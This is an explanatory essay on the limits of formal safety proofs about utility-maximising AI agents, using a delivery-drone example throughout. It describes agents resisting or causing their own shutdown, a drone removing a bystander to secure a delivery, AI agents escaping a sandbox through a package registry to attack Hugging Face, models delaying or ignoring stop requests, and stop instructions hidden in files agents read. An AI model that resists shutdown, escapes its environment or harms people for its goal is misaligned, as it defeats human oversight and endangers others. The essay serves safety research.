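# Can a proof about an AI's utility function guarantee that the AI is safe?

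## What a safety proof about a utility-maximising agent claims

An AI agent is a program that takes in information about its surroundings and acts in pursuit of a goal. Economists and AI researchers often describe the goal with a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome, or each whole history of events, a number for how much the agent prefers it. A formal safety proof shows that if an agent has a given utility function and chooses whatever leads to the highest utility on average, in a world that follows stated rules, then it has some property people want, such as letting a human switch it off. The subject draws on decision theory, game theory and formal verification, the branch of computer science concerned with proving that a program meets a written requirement.

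If engineers could prove in advance that an AI's utility function will change only in specified ways and will stay within known limits, they would seem to have a guarantee that holds however capable the AI becomes. Some programmers think existing methods come close. In certain toolchains each subroutine corresponds to a step of a proof, so the finished code is also the proof, and the compiler can have its own proof. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro call mathematical proof "humanity's most powerful tool for controlling AGIs" (artificial general intelligences, or AIs that can pursue goals across a very wide range of situations). They argue that no system, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood or do what is provably impossible.

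The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the mathematics of AI agents, expected less from proofs about such systems. MIRI (2014) described them as "especially strong probabilistic evidence", because their assumptions are uncertain. MIRI's view is the better one, because a proof can cover every line of a program and still rest on a premise about people, roads or weather that appears nowhere in the code.

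### What "bounded" can mean

People who call an AI "bounded by a utility function" may mean any of three claims, and proving one does not prove the others.

They may mean that the agent's choices maximise a function the engineers know. How much this restricts the agent depends entirely on the function. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) notes that expected utility maximisation "is compatible with any ranking of final outcomes". An agent that maximises the number of paperclips is therefore as much a utility maximiser as one that maximises human health.

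Or they may mean that the function's values lie in a finite range, say from 0 to 1. This doesn't limit what the agent does. For example, suppose the function is 1 if at least ten paperclips exist and 0 otherwise. An agent that is 99% sure it has made ten can still gain by getting to 99.9%, and it might do so by recounting, building spares, or keeping away anyone who could take the paperclips. The size of the range doesn't matter either, because multiplying every value by a thousand leaves the agent's choices unchanged.

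The remaining possibility is a satisficer, an agent that stops when things are good enough. In the forum post *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Stuart Armstrong imagines one whose utility is the number of paperclips and whose target is an expected utility of 9. It can stop once it is 90% sure of having built ten paperclips, because 0.9 × 10 = 9.

An agent designed to settle for "enough" paperclips behaves differently depending on whether the limit applies to the average number or the actual number. Armstrong's satisficer applies its target to the average, so it would accept a gamble with one chance in 10<sup>100</sup> of producing 10<sup>101</sup> paperclips. The average is 10, which meets the target, but the agent will almost certainly end up with nothing. Suppose the designer caps the count of paperclips at 9 and has the agent maximise the average of the capped count. The same gamble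 is then worth only 9 × 10<sup>−100</sup>, so the agent does better to build nine paperclips. Neither design rules out drastic means of making the paperclips.

From here on, a bounded utility function is one with a finite range and nothing more.

### The delivery agent

For example, a delivery drone might be hovering with a parcel over a flat grey surface that is either the customer's driveway or a stretch of road. Leaving the parcel on the driveway has utility 10 for the people the drone works for, and leaving it on the road has utility −20 because a car may hit it or swerve to avoid it.

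The drone's environment is everything outside it that affects what happens or responds to its actions, including the street, the traffic and the customer. The drone observes this environment only partially, because the camera image does not settle whether a driveway or a road lies below. Suppose the two are equally likely beforehand, and the image software outputs "driveway" for 80% of driveways and 20% of roads. After one "driveway" reading, the probability of a driveway is 0.8 by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Expected utility is the average of the possible utilities, weighted by their probabilities, so dropping the parcel now has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4.

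A policy is a rule that fixes which action, or which probabilities over actions, the agent takes after each history of observations and actions. "Drop the parcel after two 'driveway' readings in a row, otherwise take another picture" is a policy. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, writes the choice of a utility maximiser as

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim Q_\pi}[u(\tau)]$$

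where $\tau$ is a complete history, $u(\tau)$ is its utility, and $Q_\pi$ gives the probability of each history if the agent follows policy $\pi$. The small print is in $Q_\pi$. Those probabilities come from the agent's world model, its mathematical description of the environment, and the environment may not match. Levine's own example is a pizza drone whose map marks a highway as the delivery address. There is nothing wrong with its goal, and it sets the pizza down in traffic.

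Designers of learning systems usually score each step with a reward and add the rewards up, rather than write a utility function for whole histories. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates this with a thermostat that earns 1 for each step on which the room is within 2 degrees of 70°F, and 0 otherwise. For long runs, designers usually multiply later rewards by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts as 8.1. A thermostat that earned 1 on every step for ever would have a discounted total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Discounting any reward that has upper and lower limits gives a bounded utility function, so a proof that the function is bounded is easy and has correspondingly little value.

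For many tasks, nobody can write the reward down. Developers of language models instead show people pairs of answers, record which one each person prefers, and use these choices to train a reward model, a network that gives any answer a score. In the usual version, an answer that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred. OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model for InstructGPT, an early model of this type. A reward model is one kind of written objective, a function that designers specify or learn to represent what they want. The written objective can differ from the intended objective, which is what the designers actually want.

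*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot with three moves. Suppose the delivery drone has the same three. It can act at once. It can announce what it proposes to do and wait for a human dispatcher to approve or press the off switch. Or it can fly home and switch itself off, which has utility 0. Suppose also that the dispatcher has a better view than the drone and approves only if the surface is the driveway.

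| The drone's move | Driveway (probability 0.8) | Road (probability 0.2) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the parcel at once | 10 | −20 | 4 |
| Ask and wait | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The drone's best option is to wait, even though nobody programmed it to respect the off switch. The dispatcher's answer gives it information about the outcome, which it can use to maximise the dispatcher's utility.

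### If the assumptions hold, then the property holds

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general version. Suppose the human is rational, meaning she lets an action go ahead exactly when its utility to her is zero or more. Then an agent that maximises her utility never does worse by waiting. If the agent also gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad, waiting is strictly better than either alternative.

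The conclusion depends on every condition before the word "then". If the careful dispatcher is replaced by one who approves by tossing a coin, and the drone knows this, waiting is worth 0.5 × 4 = 2, while dropping the parcel at once is still worth 4. The utility-maximising drone therefore drops the parcel without waiting for approval. Its objective and its skill at pursuing it are the same as before, and only the premise about the dispatcher has changed.

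A later and much shorter proof depends heavily on its premises. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) discusses giving an AI the goal of being shut down and placing the shutdown button outside an inner box that confines it. Its theorem, which the paper labels informal, is that people will never create an AI with dangerous capabilities. The proof assumes that developers will first try an AI strong enough to leave the inner box but too weak to be dangerous, and will finish evaluating it before they try anything stronger. It also assumes that this AI will immediately break out and press the button, and that the developers will then stop. The conclusion follows in a couple of lines from these assumptions, which the paper concedes are "rather strong". Some of them concern the conduct of developers, which no analysis of a utility function could establish.

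Proofs about utility-maximising agents all have this shape: for an agent of a stated type, with a stated objective, in a stated kind of world, a stated property holds. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, build the point into their definition of a safety guarantee, which always holds relative to a world model. The step from assumptions to property is as certain as mathematics gets. Whether a particular machine meets the assumptions is a question of evidence, and a reader can take it up piece by piece:

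1. Does the agent have a utility function at all? Only preferences that satisfy certain consistency axioms can be summed up in one.
2. What property does the theorem establish? "Waits for approval" is a much narrower thing than "does no harm", and a drone could do the one without the other.
3. Is the written objective the intended one? Perhaps the −20 for a parcel on the road left out cyclists.
4. How well does the agent optimise? *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) considers an AI that reliably rules out an option only if another beats it by more than some threshold. Waiting beats dropping the parcel by 4 in the table. With a threshold of 5, the drone might do either.
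5. Is the trained system the agent in the theorem? Developers adjust a neural network until it earns reward. That alone does not show that the network has the reward function as its own objective.
6. Does the property carry over to successors, meaning programs that the agent creates or that it becomes by changing itself?
7. Does the world model cover the ways in which the agent can affect the real world, and the ways in which the world can surprise it?
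8. Does the running program compute what the mathematics describes?

The order is deliberate. A flawless check of the code is no comfort if the theorem was about the wrong property.

### What a proof can do that testing cannot

Most AI safety assessment today consists of tests. ARIA, a British public agency that funds research on provable safety, describes evaluating an advanced model as asking it a finite set of questions and using the sample of answers to estimate how often it behaves unsafely. Such estimates are useful but have known weaknesses. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

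Their example of a test that does yield a number is a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in. They write that one may conclude the car probably fails less than once in a million miles. Even that is generous, because a car that failed once in a million miles on average would have about a 37% chance of covering that distance without a failure. The inference also holds only while driving conditions stay the same. If human drivers get used to such cars and become more aggressive around them, the test no longer reflects the traffic the car is in.

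The difficulty is partly logical, as Kang and Kim (2026) explain in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*. (In logic, a $\Pi_1$ claim is that every case passes some mechanical check, and a $\Sigma_1$ claim is that at least one does.) "This program never does the forbidden thing" is a claim about every input and every number of steps, whereas each test checks one input for one number of steps. A single failure refutes the claim, but a finite list of passes does not establish it unless the list is known to cover every case.

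A proof gets past this because it doesn't go through the cases one by one. It usually relies on an invariant, a fact about the program's state that is true at the start, stays true after every step, and rules out a violation. Suppose the drone's program has four commands: take a picture, ask for approval, release the parcel if approval has arrived, and fly home. The requirement is that it never releases a parcel without approval. The invariant is "the parcel is on board, or approval has arrived". This is true at take-off, when the parcel is on board. Taking a picture, asking for approval and flying home keep it true because they neither release the parcel nor cancel an approval. The release command keeps it true because it works only once approval has arrived. Checking the take-off state and the four commands is therefore enough to show that no flight, however long, can reach a state where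 the parcel is gone and approval hasn't arrived.

The off-switch theorem is similarly general, but in a different way. It covers every probability the drone might assign to the driveway and every pair of utilities that could go in the table, which is more than any series of trial flights could test.

Neither argument covers a hook that snaps, because the invariant concerns commands and a broken hook drops parcels without one. A similar failure occurred in July 2026, when agents built on an unreleased OpenAI model escaped an isolated test environment that OpenAI had tested and validated, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They escaped through the package registry. OpenAI had tested it as a channel for fetching software, but the agents could also use it to send requests from the server. Kang and Kim observe that a proof of safety for the environment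 as the testers had modelled it would have been valid, and that the agents would still have escaped.

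## When an agent has a utility function, and how little that rules out

A theorem about utility maximisers applies to a delivery drone only if the drone has a utility function. In the economist's sense, an agent has a utility function if its preferences are orderly enough for one set of numbers to represent them, even if no such function is written in its code. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out exactly how orderly the preferences must be.

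Their theory is about lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, such as "70% delivery, 30% crash", and a certain outcome counts as a lottery with probability 1. The agent compares lotteries two at a time. If it likes two of them equally, it is indifferent between them. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, give the four conditions, or axioms, in roughly this form:

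1. Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent.
2. Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
3. Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, never changes which one the agent prefers. A drone that prefers delivering to flying home also prefers "heads deliver, tails crash" to "heads fly home, tails crash", as long as heads is possible.
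4. Continuity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

According to the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose average ranks every pair of lotteries as the agent does. The function is unique except for the choice of zero point and unit, which is also how the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales differ.

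### Working out one number

Suppose a drone has three possible outcomes. Delivery is the best, a crash is the worst, and a safe shutdown lies in between. We can choose the zero point and unit of the utility scale, so let delivery have utility 1 and a crash utility 0. By continuity, some gamble between delivery and a crash is as good as a guaranteed shutdown. If that gamble is a 70% chance of delivery and a 30% chance of a crash, then shutdown has utility 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

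This number predicts other choices. The drone will attempt a delivery that has an 80% chance of success and will shut down if the chance is 65%. If a fair coin decides between shutdown and certain delivery, then by independence the drone is indifferent to replacing the shutdown with a 70% chance of delivery and a 30% chance of a crash. The drone therefore values the coin toss the same as an 85% chance of delivery and a 15% chance of a crash, because 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.85.

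The general proof does this for every outcome. It replaces each outcome in a lottery with that outcome's break-even gamble between best and worst, which reduces the lottery to a single overall probability of getting the best outcome. That probability is the lottery's expected utility, and the agent prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

In the earlier table for the off-switch game, a good delivery had a utility of 10, a parcel on the road −20 and switching off 0. An agent with these utilities is indifferent between switching off and a gamble with a two-thirds chance of a good delivery and a one-third chance of a parcel on the road. A designer who is unsure about the −20 can ask whether the agent should be indifferent at those odds, which is usually easier to judge.

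### Why "safety first, always" has no utility function

Many people would like an AI to put safety ahead of everything else. A delivery drone with this priority would always choose the option with the lower probability of injuring someone, and would consider the delivery only when those probabilities were equal. It would prefer a harmless delivery to a shutdown, and a shutdown to an injury.

Continuity requires some gamble between a harmless delivery and an injury to be exactly as good as a shutdown. No such gamble exists, because the drone prefers to deliver if the chance of injury is zero and prefers to shut down if the chance is any higher, even one in a billion.

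Suppose we try to write the function anyway, with delivery worth 1 and an injury worth 0. The drone prefers delivery to shutdown, so shutdown must be worth less than 1, say 0.999999. If a flight has a one-in-two-million chance of injuring someone and is otherwise certain to deliver, its expected utility is 0.9999995. This is higher than the value of shutdown, so a drone that maximises this function takes off. Moving shutdown closer to 1 makes the acceptable risk smaller but never zero.

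A safety theorem that assumes an expected utility maximiser therefore doesn't cover the drone that gives safety absolute priority. Its designers could give safety a large but finite weight instead. They could also drop continuity, as Hausner did in 1953, and describe the preferences with several numbers compared in order of importance. But a drone that followed the absolute rule would hardly ever leave the ground, because every flight carries some risk.

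A cap on risk is more practical, and it also violates the axioms. Bowling and colleagues show this for objectives that maximise one quantity while keeping the average of another within a limit. Suppose a drone must make as many deliveries as it can while keeping the chance of injury at or below 1%. The fast route always delivers but has a 2% chance of injury, which exceeds the cap. The drone therefore prefers the slow route, which delivers 60% of the time and never injures anyone.

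Now a fair coin decides whether the drone flies. The fast route has an overall 50% chance of delivery and a 1% chance of injury, which is within the cap. The slow route has only a 30% chance of delivery, so the drone now prefers the fast route. Mixing both options with "stay at home" has reversed its preference, which violates independence. Many sensible engineering requirements have this form, and a proof about expected utility maximisers does not automatically apply to a system built to meet one.

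### What it takes to add up rewards

The four axioms provide a utility for each whole history, not a reward for each step. An easy way to get step rewards is to reward each step by the amount it changes the utility of the history so far. But Bowling and colleagues point out that this reward may depend on everything that came before the step, so computing it may require a perfect memory. The standard kind of reward in machine learning is a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest observation and action.

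For a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Let $t$ be a single step, let $A$ and $B$ be two ways events could go after it, and write $t\cdot A$ for "first $t$, then $A$". In terms of utilities, the axiom is

$$u(t\cdot A)-u(t\cdot B)=\gamma(t)\,[u(A)-u(B)]$$

where the discount factor $\gamma(t)$ may now differ from one step to another. Putting a step first can shrink the gap between $A$ and $B$ but can't widen it or reverse it. For example, if delivering is worth 10, flying home is worth 0, and taking another picture has a discount factor of 0.9, the gap after the picture must be 9.

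Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if the utility of a history is the reward for its first step plus the discounted utility of the rest:

$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

This excludes some ordinary safety rules. Suppose a dispatcher tells a drone in a single message whether it may release a parcel, and afterwards the drone sees only its camera image. The drone should prefer releasing the parcel to flying home if the answer was yes, and flying home if it was no. The earlier message reverses the preference, which no discount factor between 0 and 1 can do. The usual fix is to give the drone a memory of the answer, such as a light that stays on after approval. Releasing the parcel with the light on and releasing it with the light off are then different steps, so the designer can reward them differently.

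*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proved that some tasks have no suitable Markov reward, whether the designer describes the task by listing acceptable policies, ranking policies or ranking histories. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where any direction will do but the agent knows only its current position.

Another example from the same paper has two states and two actions, and the agent must take a different action in each state. Suppose a drone visits two houses and should leave one parcel at a front door and the other at a back door, in either order. The designer chooses four rewards, one for each door at each house. The two acceptable plans (front then back, and back then front) together collect each reward once, and so do the two unacceptable plans (front both times, and back both times). The two pairs therefore have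 the same total whatever the rewards are, so the acceptable plans can't both score higher than both unacceptable ones. Discounting the reward at the second house doesn't change this.

Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues wrote an efficient algorithm that finds a reward function for a task or reports that none exists. They ran it on batches of 200 random sets of acceptable policies, mostly in tiny environments with four states and three actions, and in nearly every batch some sets had no reward function. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but no single one that works in all of them. So a designer who knows exactly what the drone should do, but not where it will fly, may be unable to write a reward function for it.

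Keeping several rewards separate lets a designer express more tasks than a single reward does. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of policies that don't randomise, some set of separate rewards can pick out those policies. Bowling and colleagues note that such preferences violate at least one of the axioms. A designer who states the task this way no longer has the single utility function that the safety theorem was about.

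### Can others exploit an agent that has no utility function?

Reasonable goals can break the axioms, but people who expect an advanced AI to satisfy them usually argue that breaking them leaves an agent open to exploitation. Suppose a program that manages charging slots for a fleet of drones prefers slot A to slot B, B to C, and C to A. It holds A, and a trader offers C in exchange for A and one cent. The program accepts, then pays a cent to swap C for B and another to swap B for A. It now has its original slot back and is three cents poorer, and the trader can repeat the cycle.

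Philosophers call this a money pump. According to the coherence argument, an agent without a utility function is open to such losses, and a sufficiently capable agent would avoid them, so it would have a utility function. Steve Omohundro put forward an early form of this argument in 2007.

The most serious reply is that no theorem establishes the first step. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is not about trades or losses. "Dutch book" arguments are about guaranteed losses, but they show that an agent's beliefs must follow the rules of probability and do not restrict its preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest. It shows that a policy maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities exactly when no other policy is at least as good in every circumstance and better in some. But it assumes completeness, meaning that the agent can already rank all the results.

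And completeness is a real restriction. Suppose the program must choose between a flight path that saves ten minutes and one that keeps noise away from a school, and it prefers neither. If it were indifferent, saving an eleventh minute would make it prefer the faster path. If the extra minute makes no difference, the program has a gap in its preferences rather than indifference, and no single number for each path can represent that gap. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly argues that anyone who holds that rewards can express all goals must reject goals with incomparable options.

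A trader can try to exploit a program that has a gap in its preferences. Suppose the program starts with a path that saves ten minutes. Its preferences don't rank that path against the quiet one, so it accepts a swap. They don't rank the quiet path against a path that saves nine minutes either, so it swaps again and has lost a minute for nothing.

However, its preferences never required it to make both swaps. Suppose it follows the rule "never take anything worse than an option I have already turned down". After giving up the ten-minute saving, it refuses the nine-minute one and keeps the quiet path. It loses nothing by its own standards, because it never preferred saving nine minutes to the quiet path. If its preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers and its own later choices, it can always follow the rule, because it would never enter a series of trades that left it only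 with options worse than something it could have had at the start.

A problem with the completeness axiom also weakens the case for the other three. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has constructed money-pump arguments for all four axioms, but the ones for transitivity, independence and continuity assume that the agent's preferences are complete.

Some defenders of the coherence argument accept that completeness is fair to criticize, and object mainly to the charge that everybody who cites "coherence theorems" has made a mistake. Others say that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is the wrong one to cite because it assumes the probabilities are known, as in a casino. They prefer theorems that derive an agent's probabilities from its choices. They are right that this assumption matters, since a money pump against someone who violates independence works only if the victim accepts the trader's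 odds. But the theorems they prefer also assume completeness.

A better defence comes from planning ahead. Suppose the program accepts a swap only if it does no worse on either time or noise. On half of all days, someone offers it a swap that saves three minutes but adds one unit of noise. On the other days, the swap removes three units of noise but takes one extra minute. The program refuses both and gains nothing. Accepting both would save an average of one minute and one unit of noise per day, so a plan to do that is better on both counts before the program knows which kind of day it will be. A program that adopts the plan then acts as if a minute and a unit of noise were worth the same, and the gap in its preferences no longer affects what it does.

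This is a reason to expect some pressure towards complete preferences, but only if the offers come in suitable pairs and the agent can make such plans and keep to them. The critics of the coherence argument are right about the logic. Somebody writing a safety proof can't assume that the AI has a utility function just because it will be too clever to lose money. They have to justify that assumption from the design or from evidence about the system. Researchers have started to test how well the choices of language models fit the axioms, and some hope to build agents whose preferences are incomplete on purpose, so that they have no preference about when people shut them down.

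### What a machine-checked proof adds

Lean is a program that checks every step of a proof against the rules of logic. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) presents a Lean proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and recommends it as a foundation for AI alignment. *Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem* (Parsert and Kaliszyk, 2018) had already proved the theorem in Isabelle, a similar program. Bowling and colleagues also provide a Lean version of their theorem about rewards.

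Checking the steps of a proof doesn't show that a particular AI satisfies the axioms. Li's proof assumes completeness, for example, so it can't help settle the coherence dispute. It also covers only a finite set of outcomes.

The checker also can't verify that an axiom means what its author intended. For example, under the continuity axiom printed in Li's paper, if lottery p is at least as good as q, q is at least as good as r, and p is strictly better than r, then some mixture of p and r is strictly better than q and another is strictly worse. Suppose p and q are both certain delivery and r is a certain crash. The axiom then implies that some gamble between delivering and crashing is strictly better than certain delivery, which contradicts the independence axiom, under which every such gamble is strictly worse.

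An agent can satisfy both axioms as printed only if it never prefers anything to anything else. The theorem is still true, but it applies only to such an agent. Requiring q to be strictly worse than p and strictly better than r fixes this. The classical theorem isn't affected, because Parsert's *Theory Neumann_Morgenstern_Utility_Theorem* uses the usual continuity axiom, in which some mixture of p and r, possibly all p or all r, is exactly as good as q.

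An easy way to catch such mistakes is to construct one agent that prefers some outcomes to others and check that it satisfies every axiom. Li does this for independence, proving in Lean that ranking lotteries by expected utility satisfies the axiom. The same check for continuity would have failed for every utility function that gives two outcomes different values.

The paper's claims about AI need even more care. Li defines an AI with "aligned" preferences partly by a safety constraint, which requires that for every lottery with some chance of catastrophe, there is a lottery that the AI likes at least as much. The second lottery can be the same as the first, so even an AI that prefers catastrophe meets the constraint. The paper describes the constraint as a way to establish "provable upper bounds on catastrophic outcomes". Li also states that a reward model fitted to consistent data has complete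 and transitive preferences, but enters this in Lean as an axiom, so Lean accepts it without proof. The function that should compute utilities from preferences is a placeholder that returns 0 for every outcome.

Li, Tsetlin and Wang (2026), in *A Kernel-Clean Lean Mechanization of Classical Lottery in Action*, are more careful about what a check establishes. Lean can list the axioms a proof depends on beyond its stated assumptions. If the list contains only Lean's standard axioms, the proof has no hidden assumptions, but the theorem may still have large stated ones. Li and colleagues name theirs openly. They also report that their first version of one condition was too strong, and that they found the error by trying it on a simple two-part model. Someone judging a machine-checked safety proof should therefore focus on its definitions and assumptions, since Lean has already checked the steps.

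### Every policy maximises something

A proof that an AI maximises a utility function over whole histories excludes no behaviour unless the proof also restricts the function.

Take any policy $\pi$ that doesn't randomise. Give a complete history $\tau$ the utility

$$u_\pi(\tau)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if every action in } \tau \text{ is the one that } \pi \text{ picks at that point}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

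An agent that follows $\pi$ gets 1 whatever the environment does, and an agent with any chance of departing from $\pi$ has an expected utility below 1. So $\pi$ maximises $u_\pi$. If a policy chooses at random among several actions, the utility function can assign 1 to histories in which every action was one the policy might have taken. The policy still scores the maximum of 1, although other policies may tie with it.

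By this construction, a drone that flies in circles until its battery dies is a utility maximiser, and so are a drone that always waits for the dispatcher and one that never does. The program that paid three cents to get its own charging slot back is one too, because its utility function can assign 1 to histories in which it pays for every swap. It looked foolish only because we assumed that its utility depended on nothing but slots and money.

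A utility theorem therefore rules out behaviour only through what it assumes about the function. If utility may depend only on slots and money, the program with circular preferences has no utility function. If utility must be a sum of Markov rewards, the approval rule without the light has none. Stricter assumptions let a theorem exclude more behaviour but make it cover fewer agents. Without any such assumption, a designer could take a policy already known to be safe, build its function by the recipe above, and truthfully say that the AI maximises a known utility function, but this would add nothing to what the designer already knew about the policy.

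### A bounded function does not bound conduct

The utility functions in this construction take only the values 0 and 1, so they are all bounded. Every policy, however dangerous, therefore maximises some bounded utility function, and a proof that an AI's utility function is bounded excludes no behaviour either. When there are finitely many outcomes, as in Li's theorem, the proof is unnecessary because a finite list of numbers always has a largest and a smallest.

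Bounds do limit the effect of very unlikely events. If all utilities lie between 0 and 1, changing what happens in a one-in-a-billion case can change expected utility by at most a billionth. A drone with such a function won't give up a good chance of delivery for a tiny chance of something enormous.

But a small gain is enough to justify an action when nothing in the function counts against it, as with the paperclip maker that was already 99% sure of success. Suppose delivery is worth 1, everything else is worth 0, and the drone has a 99% chance of delivering. A person standing near the landing spot might interfere, and removing them, by whatever means, would raise the chance to 99.5%. The expected utility is then 0.995 if the drone removes the person and 0.99 if it leaves them alone. A drone that maximises this function removes the person, because the function gives no weight to the harm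 done to them.

The designer could subtract 0.01 from the drone's utility for harming someone. Removing the person would then be worth 0.985, and the drone would leave them alone. But if the person were likely enough to interfere that leaving them alone gave only a 95% chance of delivery, the drone would remove them despite the penalty, because 0.985 is more than 0.95.

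## Choosing a safety property that can be proved

Giving the utility function a finite range does not limit how a drone treats a bystander, so a useful safety theorem has to establish something else. For a drone with an off switch, a designer might prove that it stops when the dispatcher tells it to, which is a claim about its behavior. They might instead prove that the drone gains nothing by jamming the dispatcher's signal, a claim about its incentives, or that people end up no worse off than if it had stayed on the ground, a claim about outcomes.

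Any of these can be true while the others are false. For example, a drone may have no incentive to resist but keep flying because its receiver is broken. Even if it follows every order, it can still do harm while the dispatcher is asleep.

### What counts as stopping

Behaviour is the easiest to test, because the tester doesn't need to know why the agent stopped. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) took recordings of AI agents partway through software tasks, inserted a request to stop, and tested what seven models did next. The models could check a signature to verify whether the request came from their authorised operator. In 63,000 tests, they failed to comply with 0.8% of requests on bug-fixing tasks, 3.6% on command-line tasks, and 1.4% in sessions recorded from real developers. The highest failure rate was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on the command-line tasks. In one case,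 Kimi K3 confirmed that a request was genuine but still put off stopping, because it had finished its fix but not submitted it.

To prove even a simple property like "stops when asked", a designer has to specify who may ask. Biyani and colleagues also ran tests without signatures, hiding stop requests in files the agents read while working. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32 hidden requests. Qwen obeyed none, but without signatures it also ignored 47.5% of the genuine requests on command-line tasks. A proof that an agent stops at every request would also prove that anyone who can edit a file it reads can stop it.

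### The five conditions

Most of the mathematics of shutdown is about incentives. It goes back to *Corrigibility* (2015), in which Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong looked for a utility function that would make an agent accept correction. Their agent has a shutdown button and two utility functions, $U_N$ for its normal work and $U_S$ for shutting down. The designer has to combine these into an overall function $U$. Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, restates their five conditions roughly as follows:

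1. $U$ gives the agent an incentive to shut down, in the way $U_S$ defines, if someone presses the button.
2. $U$ gives it no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. $U$ gives it no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. $U$ gives it an incentive to build sub-agents and successors only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent pursues its normal work as $U_N$ defines it.

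The second and third conditions are hard to meet together. An agent has a reason to prevent the button from being pressed if it gets more utility by staying on, and to press the button itself if it gets more by shutting down. Soares and colleagues proved that the designs they considered fail the fourth condition, and left the problem open.

### Thornley's three theorems

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) explains why these incentives are so hard to remove. Suppose a drone estimates a 50% chance that the dispatcher will switch it off in the next minute. It can leave the switch alone, jam the signal (which cuts the chance to 10%), or send a false fault report (which raises it to 90%). None of these actions uses any resources or has any other effect.

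Thornley's First Theorem assumes that the agent meets six conditions:

1. Option Set Independence: its preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what else is available.
2. Backward Induction: it predicts what it would do next in each case and judges its present options accordingly.
3. Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation: it doesn't care in itself whether it has tampered with the switch.
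4. Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries: if it likes two lotteries equally, moving probability from one to the other makes no difference to it.
5. Transitivity, as in the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
6. Better Chances: it prefers A to B if and only if it prefers a higher chance of A, with B otherwise, to a lower one.

According to the theorem, such an agent will reliably try to prevent shutdown if it prefers the outcome of staying on, and to cause shutdown if it prefers the outcome of shutting down.

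In the proof for the drone, ON is what the drone expects if it stays on, and OFF is what it expects if it shuts down. Suppose it prefers ON to OFF. Each has three versions, because the drone may have jammed the signal, left it alone or sent the false report. The versions of ON differ only in whether and how the drone tampered, so by conditions 3 and 4 it likes them equally. The same is true of the versions of OFF. By transitivity, the drone therefore prefers ON to OFF in every version.

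Backward Induction implies that leaving the switch alone amounts to a 50% chance of ON and a 50% chance of OFF. Better Chances implies that the drone would prefer a 90% chance of ON and a 10% chance of OFF to those even chances. Jamming the signal offers the 90% chance of ON, with versions of ON and OFF that the drone likes just as much, so it prefers jamming to leaving the switch alone. By the same argument, it prefers jamming to the false report, which leaves only a 10% chance of ON, so it will always jam the signal.

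The proof never uses a number for how good ON or OFF is, so it covers agents that have no utility function, as long as they prefer one to the other.

An agent with no preference between ON and OFF would avoid this problem, but the Second Theorem shows why such agents are unusual. It assumes Option Set Independence, transitivity, and completeness (the axiom that the agent can rank any two lotteries). If an agent that meets these assumptions has no preference between X and Y, then anything it likes better than X it also likes better than Y, and likewise for anything it likes less.

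Thornley's example is an agent that discovers facts. Suppose it discovers between 0 and 5 facts, shuts down either early or late, and prefers more facts to fewer for a given shutdown time. There are 6 × 6 = 36 ways to pair an early outcome with a late one. If the agent is indifferent between 3 facts early and 3 facts late, it must prefer 4 early to 3 late. Each early outcome can tie with at most one late outcome, so the agent has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs.

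Tampering with a switch takes time and energy, but this may not deter a patient agent. The Third Theorem assumes Option Set Independence, completeness, transitivity and Pareto Indifference, the last of which means that the agent cares only about its utility at each step and when it shuts down. Suppose the agent is patient enough to give up some utility now for a gain later, and to turn down the same amount now to avoid a large enough loss later. The theorem shows that it will then also give up that amount now either to prevent a later shutdown or to cause one.

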